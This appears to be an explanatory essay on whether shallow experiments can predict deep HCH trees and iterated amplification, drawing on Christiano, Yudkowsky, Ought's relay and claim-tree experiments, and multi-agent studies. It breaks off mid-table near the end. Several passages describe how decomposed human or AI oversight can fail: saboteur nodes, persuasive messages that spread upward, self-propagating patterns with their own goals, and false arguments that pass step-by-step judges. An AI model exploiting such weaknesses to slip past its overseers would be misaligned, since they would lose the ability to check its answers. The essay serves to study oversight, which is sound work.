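# Whether shallow experiments can predict the behavior of deep HCH trees

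## HCH, depth, and what a small experiment can test

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about a person who answers a question with the help of copies of themselves. Each copy can consult further copies, forming a tree. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, first described the idea in January 2016 and reposted it as *Humans Consulting HCH* in 2018. The name, a recursive acronym, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher who later became one of the idea's main critics. Christiano wanted a precise stand-in for what a person would conclude after thinking a question through properly, which he calls "a human's enlightened judgment".

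Nobody has run a deep HCH tree. Researchers have tried small versions with people and with language models, nearly all only a few levels deep or limited to one narrow kind of task. Some critics expect a deep tree to fail in ways no small version would reveal: the copies lose track of the question's purpose as they pass it along, persuasive nonsense spreads, or the copies settle into a stable bad habit. If those critics are right, a successful small test is weak evidence about how the tree Christiano had in mind would behave.

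### A small tree

The definition of HCH starts with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. It answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* illustrates this with a person who has 15 minutes to work out 351 × 5,019. The person can ask three copies for 300 × 5,019, 50 × 5,019 and 1 × 5,019. The copy with 300 × 5,019 asks a further copy for 3 × 5,019, gets back 15,057, and adds two zeros to make 1,505,700. The other two copies return 250,950 and 5,019. The person at the top adds the three numbers and answers 1,761,669. The copy who multiplied 3 by 5,019 did so without needing to know what the result was for.

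A node is one person in the tree, who has one question, a limited time and one answer to return. A sub-answer is the answer a node returns to whoever asked it the question. Depth is the number of levels of consultation between the top question and the lowest node, so the multiplication example has a depth of two. The branching factor, b, is the number of subquestions each node asks.

HCH only works if nodes make their questions smaller. Vaniver pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the chain of copies goes on forever and none of them does any work. A sensible Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. If he can't prove a conjecture, he might ask copies of himself to prove three lemmas that would together settle it, and the copy given the first lemma might split it into three smaller ones.

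A full HCH tree with branching factor b and depth d has 1 + b + b² + … + b^d nodes, so its size grows exponentially with depth. With b = 5, a tree of depth 3 has 156 nodes. At 15 minutes per node, that is 39 hours of work, which a research team could pay for. A tree of depth 20 has about 10^14 nodes and would take more than three billion years of work, far more than any recruiting effort could cover.

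In weak HCH, a node can ask a copy one question and get one answer back, with no further exchange. In strong HCH, a node can also send follow-up messages to a copy it has already consulted, and can pass along pointers to data or to other copies without opening them.

How much either version could achieve depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that people can solve hard tasks by splitting them into small self-contained tasks for workers who never see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine working for 15 minutes with 100 fast copies of oneself on call, then to give each copy 100 more, and to consider whether any tasks would stay out of reach. Opinions differ widely. A commenter asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had ten queries and one day of thought, which makes about 1.1 billion people. He guessed that it could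 go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers allowed, but added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough to get fluent in calculus.

Some abilities are clearly lost when a task is split. *Universality and Security Amplification* discusses translation, an example Christiano credits to the researcher Wei Dai. A bilingual person translates a sentence using a skill they cannot inspect, so they cannot divide the job among people who each see a fragment. Christiano proposes to split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. After enough rounds, he writes, the system may have lost all knowledge of French and only be able to advise consulting a dictionary. He hopes that a tree of such limited workers could still work out nearly anything by reasoning, given access to outside information. A shallow tree of these workers would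 perform badly whether or not he is right about deep trees.

### Building the tree one level at a time

Christiano's plan for approaching HCH without 10^14 people is iterated amplification. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, begin with a human expert H and an untrained model X. They write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H plus several copies of X. H receives a question, puts subquestions to X, reads the sub-answers and composes an answer. X then learns to predict what the team would have answered. A critique called *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* compresses the whole procedure into one line:

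A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

Here A[n] is the model after n rounds, and "distil" means training a faster imitation of the team.

Suppose the imitation were perfect. A[0] is useless, so H starts out working alone, and A[1] learns to imitate that. In the next round H consults copies of A[1], forming a tree of depth one, which A[2] imitates. A[3] imitates a tree of depth two. By A[21] the model imitates a tree of depth 20, although H never consults more than a handful of assistants at any point. Actual training has no sharp boundaries between these rounds, and the model can learn shortcuts instead of reproducing the tree. But the target still deepens one level at a time, and each level depends on the one below.

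Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as applying a permutation of 64 items up to 64 times in a row, or finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned all five almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. So training level by level can be stable, at least when every decomposition is correct. The decompositions in this experiment were correct because a hand-written algorithm was used in place of H. The researchers say their results don't show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

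HCH is appealing because it defines considered judgment exactly and offers a route towards it in small steps, each of which a person can inspect. If the first few steps don't help predict the later ones, an overseer who has checked rounds one to three has no particular reason to trust round 20, and the route loses most of its value. Depth is starting to matter in practice. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a model learns when to hand a subtask to a new instance of itself, and those instances can start further instances.

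### The inductive argument

The case for trusting a deep tree has the form of a proof by induction. The questions at the bottom are simple enough for a person to answer well unaided. If a person who receives good sub-answers always returns a good answer, then the people at each higher level also give good answers. On this argument, twenty levels are as safe as two, and we only need to establish how one person behaves with one set of sub-answers.

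On this view, a shallow experiment is the right tool because a two-level tree contains the entire inductive step, in which someone asks subquestions, reads the answers and composes an answer to the original question. If that step gives good results in enough trials, the argument extends them to deeper trees by induction.

But the induction needs the step to hold for every combination of question and sub-answers that occurs anywhere in a deep tree. An experiment tests the step on perhaps a few hundred combinations, all produced by a shallow tree. In a tree with b = 5 and 20 levels, each sub-answer that reaches the top condenses the work of more than 20 trillion people. It might be a brilliant summary, or it might be an argument far more sophisticated than anything the reader has seen, with a flaw that nobody could spot in 15 minutes. No shallow experiment has given a reader a sub-answer like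 this.

Small tests can still undermine the induction by showing that its step fails at shallow depth. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study in which delegating subtasks helped on factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks brought out what a conversation was about, but splitting the task lost the question of whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The final judgment could therefore be worthless even if every sub-answer was accurate. For that kind of task, split in that way, a shallow tree is enough to reveal the problem.

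Ought raises a related worry that computations in large trees may fail for non-local reasons. Each person acts sensibly given what they can see, but the whole computation fails because no one sees the big picture. An experimenter who graded nodes one at a time would find no mistakes. Ought suggests letting a node retrieve a record of the whole tree and have copies examine it, but admits that reasoning about a huge computation in small pieces may be hard for the same reasons as the original problem.

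### What depth could change

The most obvious effect of depth is that errors add up. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If each node represents one day, a tree of 156 nodes will almost certainly contain no saboteur, while a tree of 10^14 nodes will contain about a hundred million. A small test couldn't measure a rate that low. Even if all 156 nodes behave well, the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

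Raw failure counts overstate the danger, because nodes can check each other. Christiano proposes combining several copies so that one bad member cannot decide the group's answer, which might reduce the failure rate from one in a million to one in a billion. The 20-level tree would still contain about a hundred thousand failures, so the checking has to happen at every level or be repeated until the rate falls further. Checking also relies on the copies failing independently. Christiano points out that if a clever argument persuades one copy of him to sabotage the work, it will persuade ten copies too. Copies of one person share every blind spot, so independence is an especially poor assumption for HCH.

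Depth can also change the inputs that nodes receive. Christiano has an interesting argument that the change is for the better, at least for questions on their way down. He imagines drawing questions at random by a mixture of methods. Half the time, the method is to draw a random question and then take one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability of drawing question Q, he defines its complexity as

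k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so that common questions are simple and rare ones complex. A subquestion like "when did this happen?" comes up under a great many parent questions, and each parent adds to its probability. It therefore tends to be more common, and so simpler, than any of its parents. With N subquestions per parent, this works as long as no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability. For N = 16, each split has to throw away about five bits of information about the parent question. Go down far enough and every question is an ordinary one that testers could have tried in advance.

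Christiano estimates that ten people, each generating a query every 30 seconds, would produce about two million a year, and that a test of 100 million is feasible with some help. He would feel "pretty safe" relying on 10^8 random queries to contain no attack, meaning no message that makes a person stop cooperating. He would feel "pretty unsafe" at 10^30, and he does not know where between those numbers the danger begins. If the questions in a 20-level tree were random draws of this kind, their number would fall in the range where he is unsure.

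Christiano concedes that his definition of complexity cannot be the right one. A bigger limitation for judging depth is that the simplification applies only to questions. A node's input also includes sub-answers, which can become stranger as the tree beneath them grows. Christiano and colleagues faced the same difficulty in training, where the questions have to cover every subquestion that will ever come up. They leave it to the system's designer to ensure this coverage, though in their toy problems it was automatic.

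Selection among messages is the least familiar of the three effects. People repeat only some of what they read. If they are more likely to repeat one kind of message, it takes up a growing share of what the higher nodes read, whether or not it is true. Suppose its ratio to other messages grows by half at each level. After three levels, the ratio is about 3.4 times its starting value, a change that researchers running a small experiment could easily mistake for noise. After 20 levels, it is more than 3,000 times its starting value. Christiano lists this among the open problems in *Universality and Security Amplification*, where he says that the group selects among patterns that propagate through it, and that the winning patterns might pursue goals of their own.

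A commenter on the original HCH post imagined the extreme case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. A tree in which everyone does this fits the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never ends, the definition allows more than one solution, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones. A finite tree does not have this ambiguity, but it could still contain an answer that spreads once some node produces it. A test with three levels gives such an answer very little opportunity to appear.

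A shallow result carries over to deeper trees only if whatever the experiment measures per level stays the same from one level to the next. Deep nodes must receive inputs like those in the test, or easier ones. Failures must be independent enough for checking to work, and those that remain after checking must be rare enough for the number of nodes. No message can spread just because people like to repeat it. When all these conditions hold, the induction holds too, and a small experiment is good evidence about a tree of any size.

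Experimenters can test part of this list. They can run the same task at depths one to four and see whether the failure rate per level stays constant. They can also plant bad sub-answers and count how many the node reading them fails to catch, which is more informative than waiting for bad ones to occur naturally. Neither method tests inputs that only a deep tree would produce.

Failure in a small experiment is also a poor guide to how deep trees behave, but for a different reason. If 156 people cannot solve a problem in 15 minutes each, there may be too few of them.

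### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, was the first clear statement of the dispute over depth. Yudkowsky first argues that if good and moral people were trained to operate the parts of a general-purpose computer by hand, with none of them seeing the whole, the program they ran would not inherit their goodness. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and route messages to each other's phone numbers without any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding them.

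Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. His plan is to start with weak agents that have no such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimization together, and that the plan fails if they do. The inductive step therefore claims that each round of combination adds no such pressures, which is harder to check than whether an answer is correct.

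Yudkowsky makes his sharpest point about extrapolation with an imaginary Go program whose moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer. An optimist trains a second network to jump straight to the state the program reaches after 100 steps, runs it on from there, and expects the play to keep improving. But the program may have a ceiling, and the early gains don't show where it is. Worse, without an outside score, the system can judge its play only by its own evaluation. Christiano answered that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long, and that people, even ones with only a short time each, will eventually converge on good enough answers. That belief accounts for much of their disagreement, but it concerns the limit of a long process, so the first hundred steps are weak evidence for or against it.

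They also disagreed about how much a node can do in its allotted time. Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. But he doubted that people who start out knowing only arithmetic, and can just about reach algebra in their one day, could together invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. One commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could replicate any human intellectual progress, but was much more skeptical of a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. A week leaves time to absorb what others have found and add to it, but the commenter feared that people with ten minutes would become "human transistors" running a program that none of them understood. Christiano responded that knowledge can be divided as well as labor, with different people responsible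 for different parts of a theory. If the commenter is right, how long each node works matters as much as depth, and experiments that give people ten or fifteen minutes test a harder version of HCH than the one with day-long nodes.

Both men wanted evidence, and Christiano suggested that they "actually run the experiment" on simpler tasks than Hessian-free optimization. He expected good demonstrations within one or two years. For hard tasks, he suggested that ordinary people fill in most of the sub-answers as stubs, and that a skeptic could challenge any stub and have it worked out in detail. With b = 5, following a single path down through 20 levels takes about 100 answers, instead of about 10^14 for the full tree. This would test whether questions can keep splitting that far down, but not what happens as answers pass back up, since the stubs come from people with no tree beneath them. Two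 years later, a reader asked whether the demonstrations had materialized. Christiano reported reasonable progress on some easier physics problems, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped.

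## Ought's relay programming game

In the autumn of 2018 Ought, a non-profit that studies factored cognition, had programmers work on maths puzzles one after another for ten minutes each. Each programmer started from the notes and code that earlier ones had left. One chain reached 41 people.

The idea came from Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper with Christiano. He wanted to know how much slower a group becomes when nobody may work for more than ten minutes, and how the slowdown changes with the length of a turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, while two-week turns seemed quite a bit easier.

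The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of two or more positive integers. The first player saw only the problem, and made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of this work took over both. The relay ended when a player computed the correct answer, which the website can check.

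Ben Goldhaber led the project and published a full account with Owain Evans in July 2020. The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems they started. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five people. The other 15 got at most 50 minutes of work each, so some may have failed only because they ran out of players.

Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes alone for a problem like these. Four of the relays compare with that as follows, counting each turn as a full ten minutes:

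| Problem | Turns | Relay time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 130 minutes | Answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 410 minutes | Unsolved |

An unsolved relay has no finishing time, so we can't calculate from these figures how many times slower the relay was. Goldhaber and Evans say only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone.

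### The chain of 41 players

The longest chain worked on Project Euler's *Step Numbers*. In a step number, neighboring digits differ by one, as in 45656. The task is to count the step numbers below 10^40 that contain all ten digits. There are far too many to list, but a program can build them one digit at a time, keeping track of which digits each number already contains. The players' code tracked the digits with a bitmask, a row of true-or-false marks. One line wrongly marked a number's first digit as false, meaning absent.

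The players made substantial progress, but the bug remained when the last of them finished. The problem had become so large and complex that finding the faulty line in ten minutes was hard. A small test might have exposed it, since the only ten-digit number that qualifies is 9876543210, and a program that overlooks the leading 9 would reject it. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) lists writing tests for subproblems among the strategies that seemed to help, along with using part of a turn to prepare the next player's turn.

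In HCH terms, this chain is a tree with a branching factor of one and a depth of 40. With a branching factor of five, the same depth would take about 10^28 nodes. But the chain is weaker evidence about depth than its length suggests. A relay stops as soon as someone has the answer, so it only reaches 41 players if the first 40 fail. The longest chain would therefore probably have a hard problem or a hidden mistake, even if depth does no harm.

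The bug's survival is more informative. If it was in the code for 30 turns and each player had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding it, its chance of surviving them all would be about 4 percent. So either each player's chance was probably well below one in ten, or the players tended to miss it for the same reasons. Thirty people looking for ten minutes each were less effective than one person looking for five hours would have been.

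Ought could have measured this with a shallow experiment, by giving the faulty code to 30 new players separately and counting how many found the mistake. But the code and notes had grown over many turns, so an experimenter who ran only two or three turns would have tested people on much tidier material.

HCH also has options that a chain lacks. A node that suspected a bug could ask one copy to check how the program starts and another to check how it adds a digit, and neither would need to know what the program was for. It could also ask several copies the same question and compare their answers. A relay player could leave such requests in the notes, but only one person at a time could act on them. But a node in the tree would still have to think of making these requests.

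One player later described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. Turns went best when an earlier player had split off a small task. In one problem about prime numbers, that task was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which requires no knowledge of the rest of the problem. Factored cognition is meant to work this way, but it depends on someone finding the right piece to split off.

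The overhead persisted when people worked in a tree. In the same period, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions in which groups of seven to ten people split questions into subquestions. The questions nearly always came from the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Players generally had 90 seconds per piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

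When a reader asked what the relay showed about the larger scientific question, Goldhaber said he couldn't conclude much. The groups found the problems hard, but he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame. Ought had given similar reasons at the time, saying that some players could not have solved these problems even with no time limit, and that people needed several attempts to learn to leave their work in good order for the next player instead of pushing ahead. Goldhaber took away some practical lessons, such as deciding what result a piece of work should produce before anyone starts on it.

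### Wentworth and Shah on human organizations

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a much stronger conclusion in August 2022, in a post he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people should have expected this. His account fits only part of the record, because the Prize Strings players built on each other's work and got the right answer.

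Wentworth's explanation is that clean ways of splitting a problem are scarce. He gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would write a better one. People have had centuries and plenty of financial incentive to fix this, and he thinks they have no good general solution. He accepts that many tasks can be split, as assembly lines show, but he worries that solving alignment will involve at least one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial.

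Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. Shlegeris's original example was a puzzle about rearranging the digits of cube numbers, which he thought he could probably solve in five hours. Shah expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long, which is over 250 hours, or 1,500 players. He doubted it would ever finish unless one player could solve the puzzle alone in under ten minutes. With a 45-minute puzzle, he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first four players' work and solve it alone. He would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

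Shah was the more hopeful of the two about HCH, but he still expected the relay to go badly. If both sides expect the same result, seeing it should not change either side's view much. Their actual disagreement was about whether human organizations are good evidence about HCH.

Shah thinks bureaucracies are a poor guide to HCH, partly because people in a typical bureaucracy don't seem committed to its official goals, whereas every node in HCH is supposed to be trying to answer the question. Wentworth replied that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, and that persuasive messages can spread through a group whatever its members intend. Wei Dai agreed with Shah. The economic theories he had studied explain large firms and market failures by assuming that people want different things, and most of the inefficiencies disappear without that assumption. Wentworth answered that, in his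 experience at startups of about 20 people, coordination was difficult even though everyone seemed to be on the same side.

Copies of a model may also fail to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of one language model in a game where each copy needed information that others held. Copies lost nothing by sharing, and all had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17 percent as many tasks as perfect cooperation would allow. They did no better when the software sent all the requests for them and they mainly had to reply. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 percent. The gap between these two 2025 models suggests that cooperation depends on which model is copied.

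Shah also argued that teaching an elaborate procedure to a thousand employees takes about a thousand times the effort of teaching it to one, whereas HCH's designers only have to teach it once if every node is the same model. He suspected that the relay players would have done much better with a procedure agreed in advance. Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that if HCH depends on it, testing such procedures on people should be a high priority.

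Later experiments with AI agents support Shah on this point. Yadav and colleagues told models that struggled to carry out the task exactly when to ask, share and submit, which roughly doubled their scores. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) covers 25,000 tasks and groups of 4 to 256 agents. Among strong models, the choice of coordination procedure changed the quality of the work by 44 percent, while the choice of model changed it by about 14 percent.

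### Whether size changes the picture

Shah also pointed out that if each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a bureaucracy of 2^100 agents, or about 10^30. He expected the approximation to be fairly bad, but thought a group this size would have strategies available that no human bureaucracy has. Wentworth replied that the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He said this might reverse at some enormous size, but people could say the same in defense of almost any idea, so he wanted a separate reason to expect a reversal.

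Shah largely agreed. Size is a reason for optimism only if a team of people with 15 minutes each does at least slightly better than one such person. He believed it does, based on his other arguments and his experience of small teams. He brought up 2^100 mainly to warn against trusting intuitions about huge trees, a warning that also applies to hopeful intuitions.

Shah and Wentworth then compared how they expected groups of themselves to perform. Shah thought a coalition of Shahs would do far better than one, given time to get used to a procedure. Wentworth thought a small team of Wentworths would do much better than he does alone, and that a larger group would be fine mainly because it wouldn't use many of its members. So they agreed about small teams, the only size that experiments with people can test.

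In an earlier discussion, a commenter told Wentworth that the failures of bureaucracies show at most that HCH is inefficient, since it could spend more than 99 percent of its effort on checking, with many groups working on the same question and criticizing each other. Wentworth answered that this doesn't help someone who can't tell a real expert from a prestigious fake, because they can't tell which checker to trust either. This is probably his best argument, and it doesn't depend on the tree's depth, so an experimenter could test it by giving one person two conflicting expert answers and seeing how often that person picks the right one.

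Experiments with AI agents also provide some evidence about group size. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of identical agents six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without internet access. One agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. In another task, several agents in a group of 32 approved a piece of code before one of them found a case where it failed. The group withdrew its approval until the author had fixed the problem, whereas nobody in the 41-player relay had time to check and correct work in this way.

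Bigger groups did better, but they also did far more work. Every group had six hours, so 1,024 agents had about a thousand times as much working time as one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends comparing teams with single agents at equal computation, and cites a study in which single agents matched or beat several kinds of team under that condition. Wentworth had made the same point about people. A hundred people can obviously get more done in a month than one, but factored cognition depends on whether they can do so when nobody does a large share of the work. The pandoc agents worked for hours and could see the whole goal, which makes them more like colleagues at a company than nodes with ten minutes each.

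OpenAI has used even larger groups. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), around 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A tree with two subquestions per node reaches that size at a depth of about 12, whereas Shah was talking about 100 rounds.

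## Ought's claim trees about film reviews

In its next round of experiments with people, Ought set the depth itself, whereas nobody had chosen the length of the relay chains. Judges assessed the same claims about film reviews with no supporting argument, with a one-step argument and with a two-layer argument.

### From splitting tasks to splitting the checking

In the relay and the SAT sessions, people produced an answer piece by piece, which Ought calls factored generation. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which people check other people's answers piece by piece. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a request to list the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation participants come up with the list, while in factored evaluation they compare two candidate answers and pick the better one.

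Ought switched partly because tasks of any interesting complexity required extremely large trees. It could save work by letting "oracles", participants with full background information and unlimited time, answer the easier subquestions. It could save more by having an adversary choose which branches to work out, with the aim of finding one where splitting fails. With both changes, though, the set-up was already close to checking an expert's answer. Ought also saw little point in assembling an answer from small pieces when an expert or a trained model could already give it, and it noted that checking is often easier than solving, as with a completed Sudoku. Its remaining reason was that evaluations help train a model that can't copy a demonstration exactly, by showing which of its imperfect attempts is better.

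Factored evaluation is an easier test than HCH itself because an expert who knows the whole text supplies the argument. The people in the tree only have to check it, whereas in HCH they would also have to find it. Success would therefore show less than success at factored generation, but failure would still matter a great deal because every HCH node has to judge the sub-answers it receives.

The first version was a game about album reviews from the music site Pitchfork. A judge had to work out what the reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters and so never saw the whole review. After 90-second limits made people frantic in the SAT sessions, Ought had come to prefer limiting how much they could read and write. Two experts who knew the full review proposed different answers, one honest and one meant to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and neither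 expert could misquote the review. Each question produced two more competing answers, and a new judge chose between them the same way. The process stopped when a judge decided without asking anything.

These trees became too large as well. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments covering 42 subquestions over more than two months and never answered the top question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Christiano had proposed a similar shortcut to Yudkowsky the year before.

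Ought had also hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win. They mostly found strategies that suited the rules of the game or the style of Pitchfork reviews, so Ought decided to design strategies in-house and test them on single-layer trees first. William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, had suggested that experts write out a complete layered argument in advance for judges to check. The film-review experiment roughly follows this plan.

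### Judging one step at a time

Saunders and colleagues at Ought published the experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90 percent confident that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotes from the review.

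Ought made three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with supporting and rebuttal quotes. At depth 2, the claim rested on a few subclaims, each with its own quotes.

Each judge saw only one step of the argument and did not see the review. Some judges read one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others read the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step.

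Ought's depth numbers are one higher than those for HCH, so a depth-2 claim tree, which has two layers of judges, corresponds to an HCH tree of depth one. The judges never read each other's conclusions, because the judge at the top assumes that the subclaims are true. The experiment can therefore show how well people check small steps, but not whether an answer drifts or a persuasive message spreads as it passes up the tree.

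Ought turned the estimates into a verdict with a weakest-link rule, under which a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree passes. A step passes if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates exceeds a chosen threshold. If four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 percent. A low percentile therefore lets the most skeptical judges decide whether a step passes.

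### Accuracy at three depths

The experts wrote 51 claims, and Ought collected enough estimates at every step for 49 of them. Of those 49, 24 were true and 25 were false. The judges made 2,722 estimates, including 1,552 at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it chose the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 0.8.

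| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51, the total number of claims, but the counts for depth 2 add up to only 49. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

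Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which makes the results at all three depths look better than they should. The depth-0 result gives some idea of the size of this effect. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false they got only 20 of 51 claims right. With fitted settings, their accuracy was 0.55. The fitted result at depth 2 is much better. Judges there accepted ten true claims and only one false one, so they were probably responding to real evidence.

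The comparison between depths 1 and 2 is much weaker. Ought says its results don't show whether the two differ significantly. At depth 1, 33 of 51 verdicts were correct, and at depth 2, 34 of 49 were. If this gap of about five percentage points is real, an experimenter would need roughly 1,500 claims at each depth to have a good chance of detecting it, assuming errors at the two depths are independent. Depth 2 also had some advantages. Ought told experts to write claims that suited a depth-2 argument, and judges at the top of depth-2 trees could read up to 400 characters of subclaims, while judges at depth 1 got 200 characters of supporting quotes.

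The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps. On most steps their average estimate was above 50 percent, even when the claim was false. If people share a tendency to believe what they read, averaging more people's estimates doesn't remove it, which is why a low percentile worked better than the mean. But the results depend heavily on the percentile and threshold chosen. At depth 2, the 1st percentile with a threshold of 29 percent gives a precision of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.67, while the median with a threshold of 75 percent gives a precision of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55.

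### A false claim that passed

Ought examined the method's errors under an intermediate setting, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50 percent. Nine false claims passed and twelve true claims failed.

One of the false claims was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these words could easily picture teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, and the review mentions that one has graduated from college. But the evidence is spread over several passages, and the second expert could not fit it into a short rebuttal quote.

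Ought describes the general pattern in terms of probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the supporting quote and t the full text of the review. In many of these cases,

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

so a judge who believes the claim after reading q is reasoning well from what is on the page. More careful judges wouldn't fix this, and neither would a larger number of them, since they would all read "kids" and "brats" in the same way.

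A deeper tree might fix this. Ought proposes letting the second expert answer with a claim of their own, such as "these characters are adults", and support it with further quotes. Another judge could then check that claim separately. The change would also help with a more common problem, in which an argument leaves something out, because the second expert can't use a quote to point out that evidence is missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false positives. In one case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The reviewer was in fact pleased about the film's artistic take on history.

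Written rebuttals may not help much. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) reports a similar test, in which people with limited access to a passage read arguments for two possible answers. Earlier work had found that reading one argument for each answer didn't make people more accurate, and in this test adding counter-arguments didn't help either. Those readers had to weigh whole arguments, though, while Ought's judges would only have to weigh one small step.

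Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 failures on true claims. In six of the 12, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. For example, one review describes a woman named Ruth who puts up with a racist at work, a jerk in a pickup truck and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it says so. Ought expects larger trees to handle such cases. That depends on whether people who each judge one part can together recover the overall impression. When researchers split up the task of detecting deception, that impression was lost.

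### Extrapolating to depth 5

Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth and predicted that trees of depth 5 would give reliable verdicts on a wider range of claims than trees of depth 2. Under the weakest-link rule, this requires much better performance on each step.

Suppose each step in a true claim's tree passes with the same probability p, independently of the others. At depth 2, true claims had a recall of 0.42 over an average of 4.2 steps, so

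p^4.2 = 0.42, which gives p ≈ 0.81

A depth-5 tree with three subclaims under each claim has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. At 81 percent per step, the method would accept fewer than one true claim in ten billion. To keep recall at 0.42, steps would have to pass about 99.3 percent of the time. The same calculation for other depths gives:

| Claim-tree depth | Steps | Recall at 81% per step | Failure rate per step that keeps recall at 0.42 |
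|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 (measured) | 42% | 19% |
| 3 | 13 | about 7% | 6.5% |
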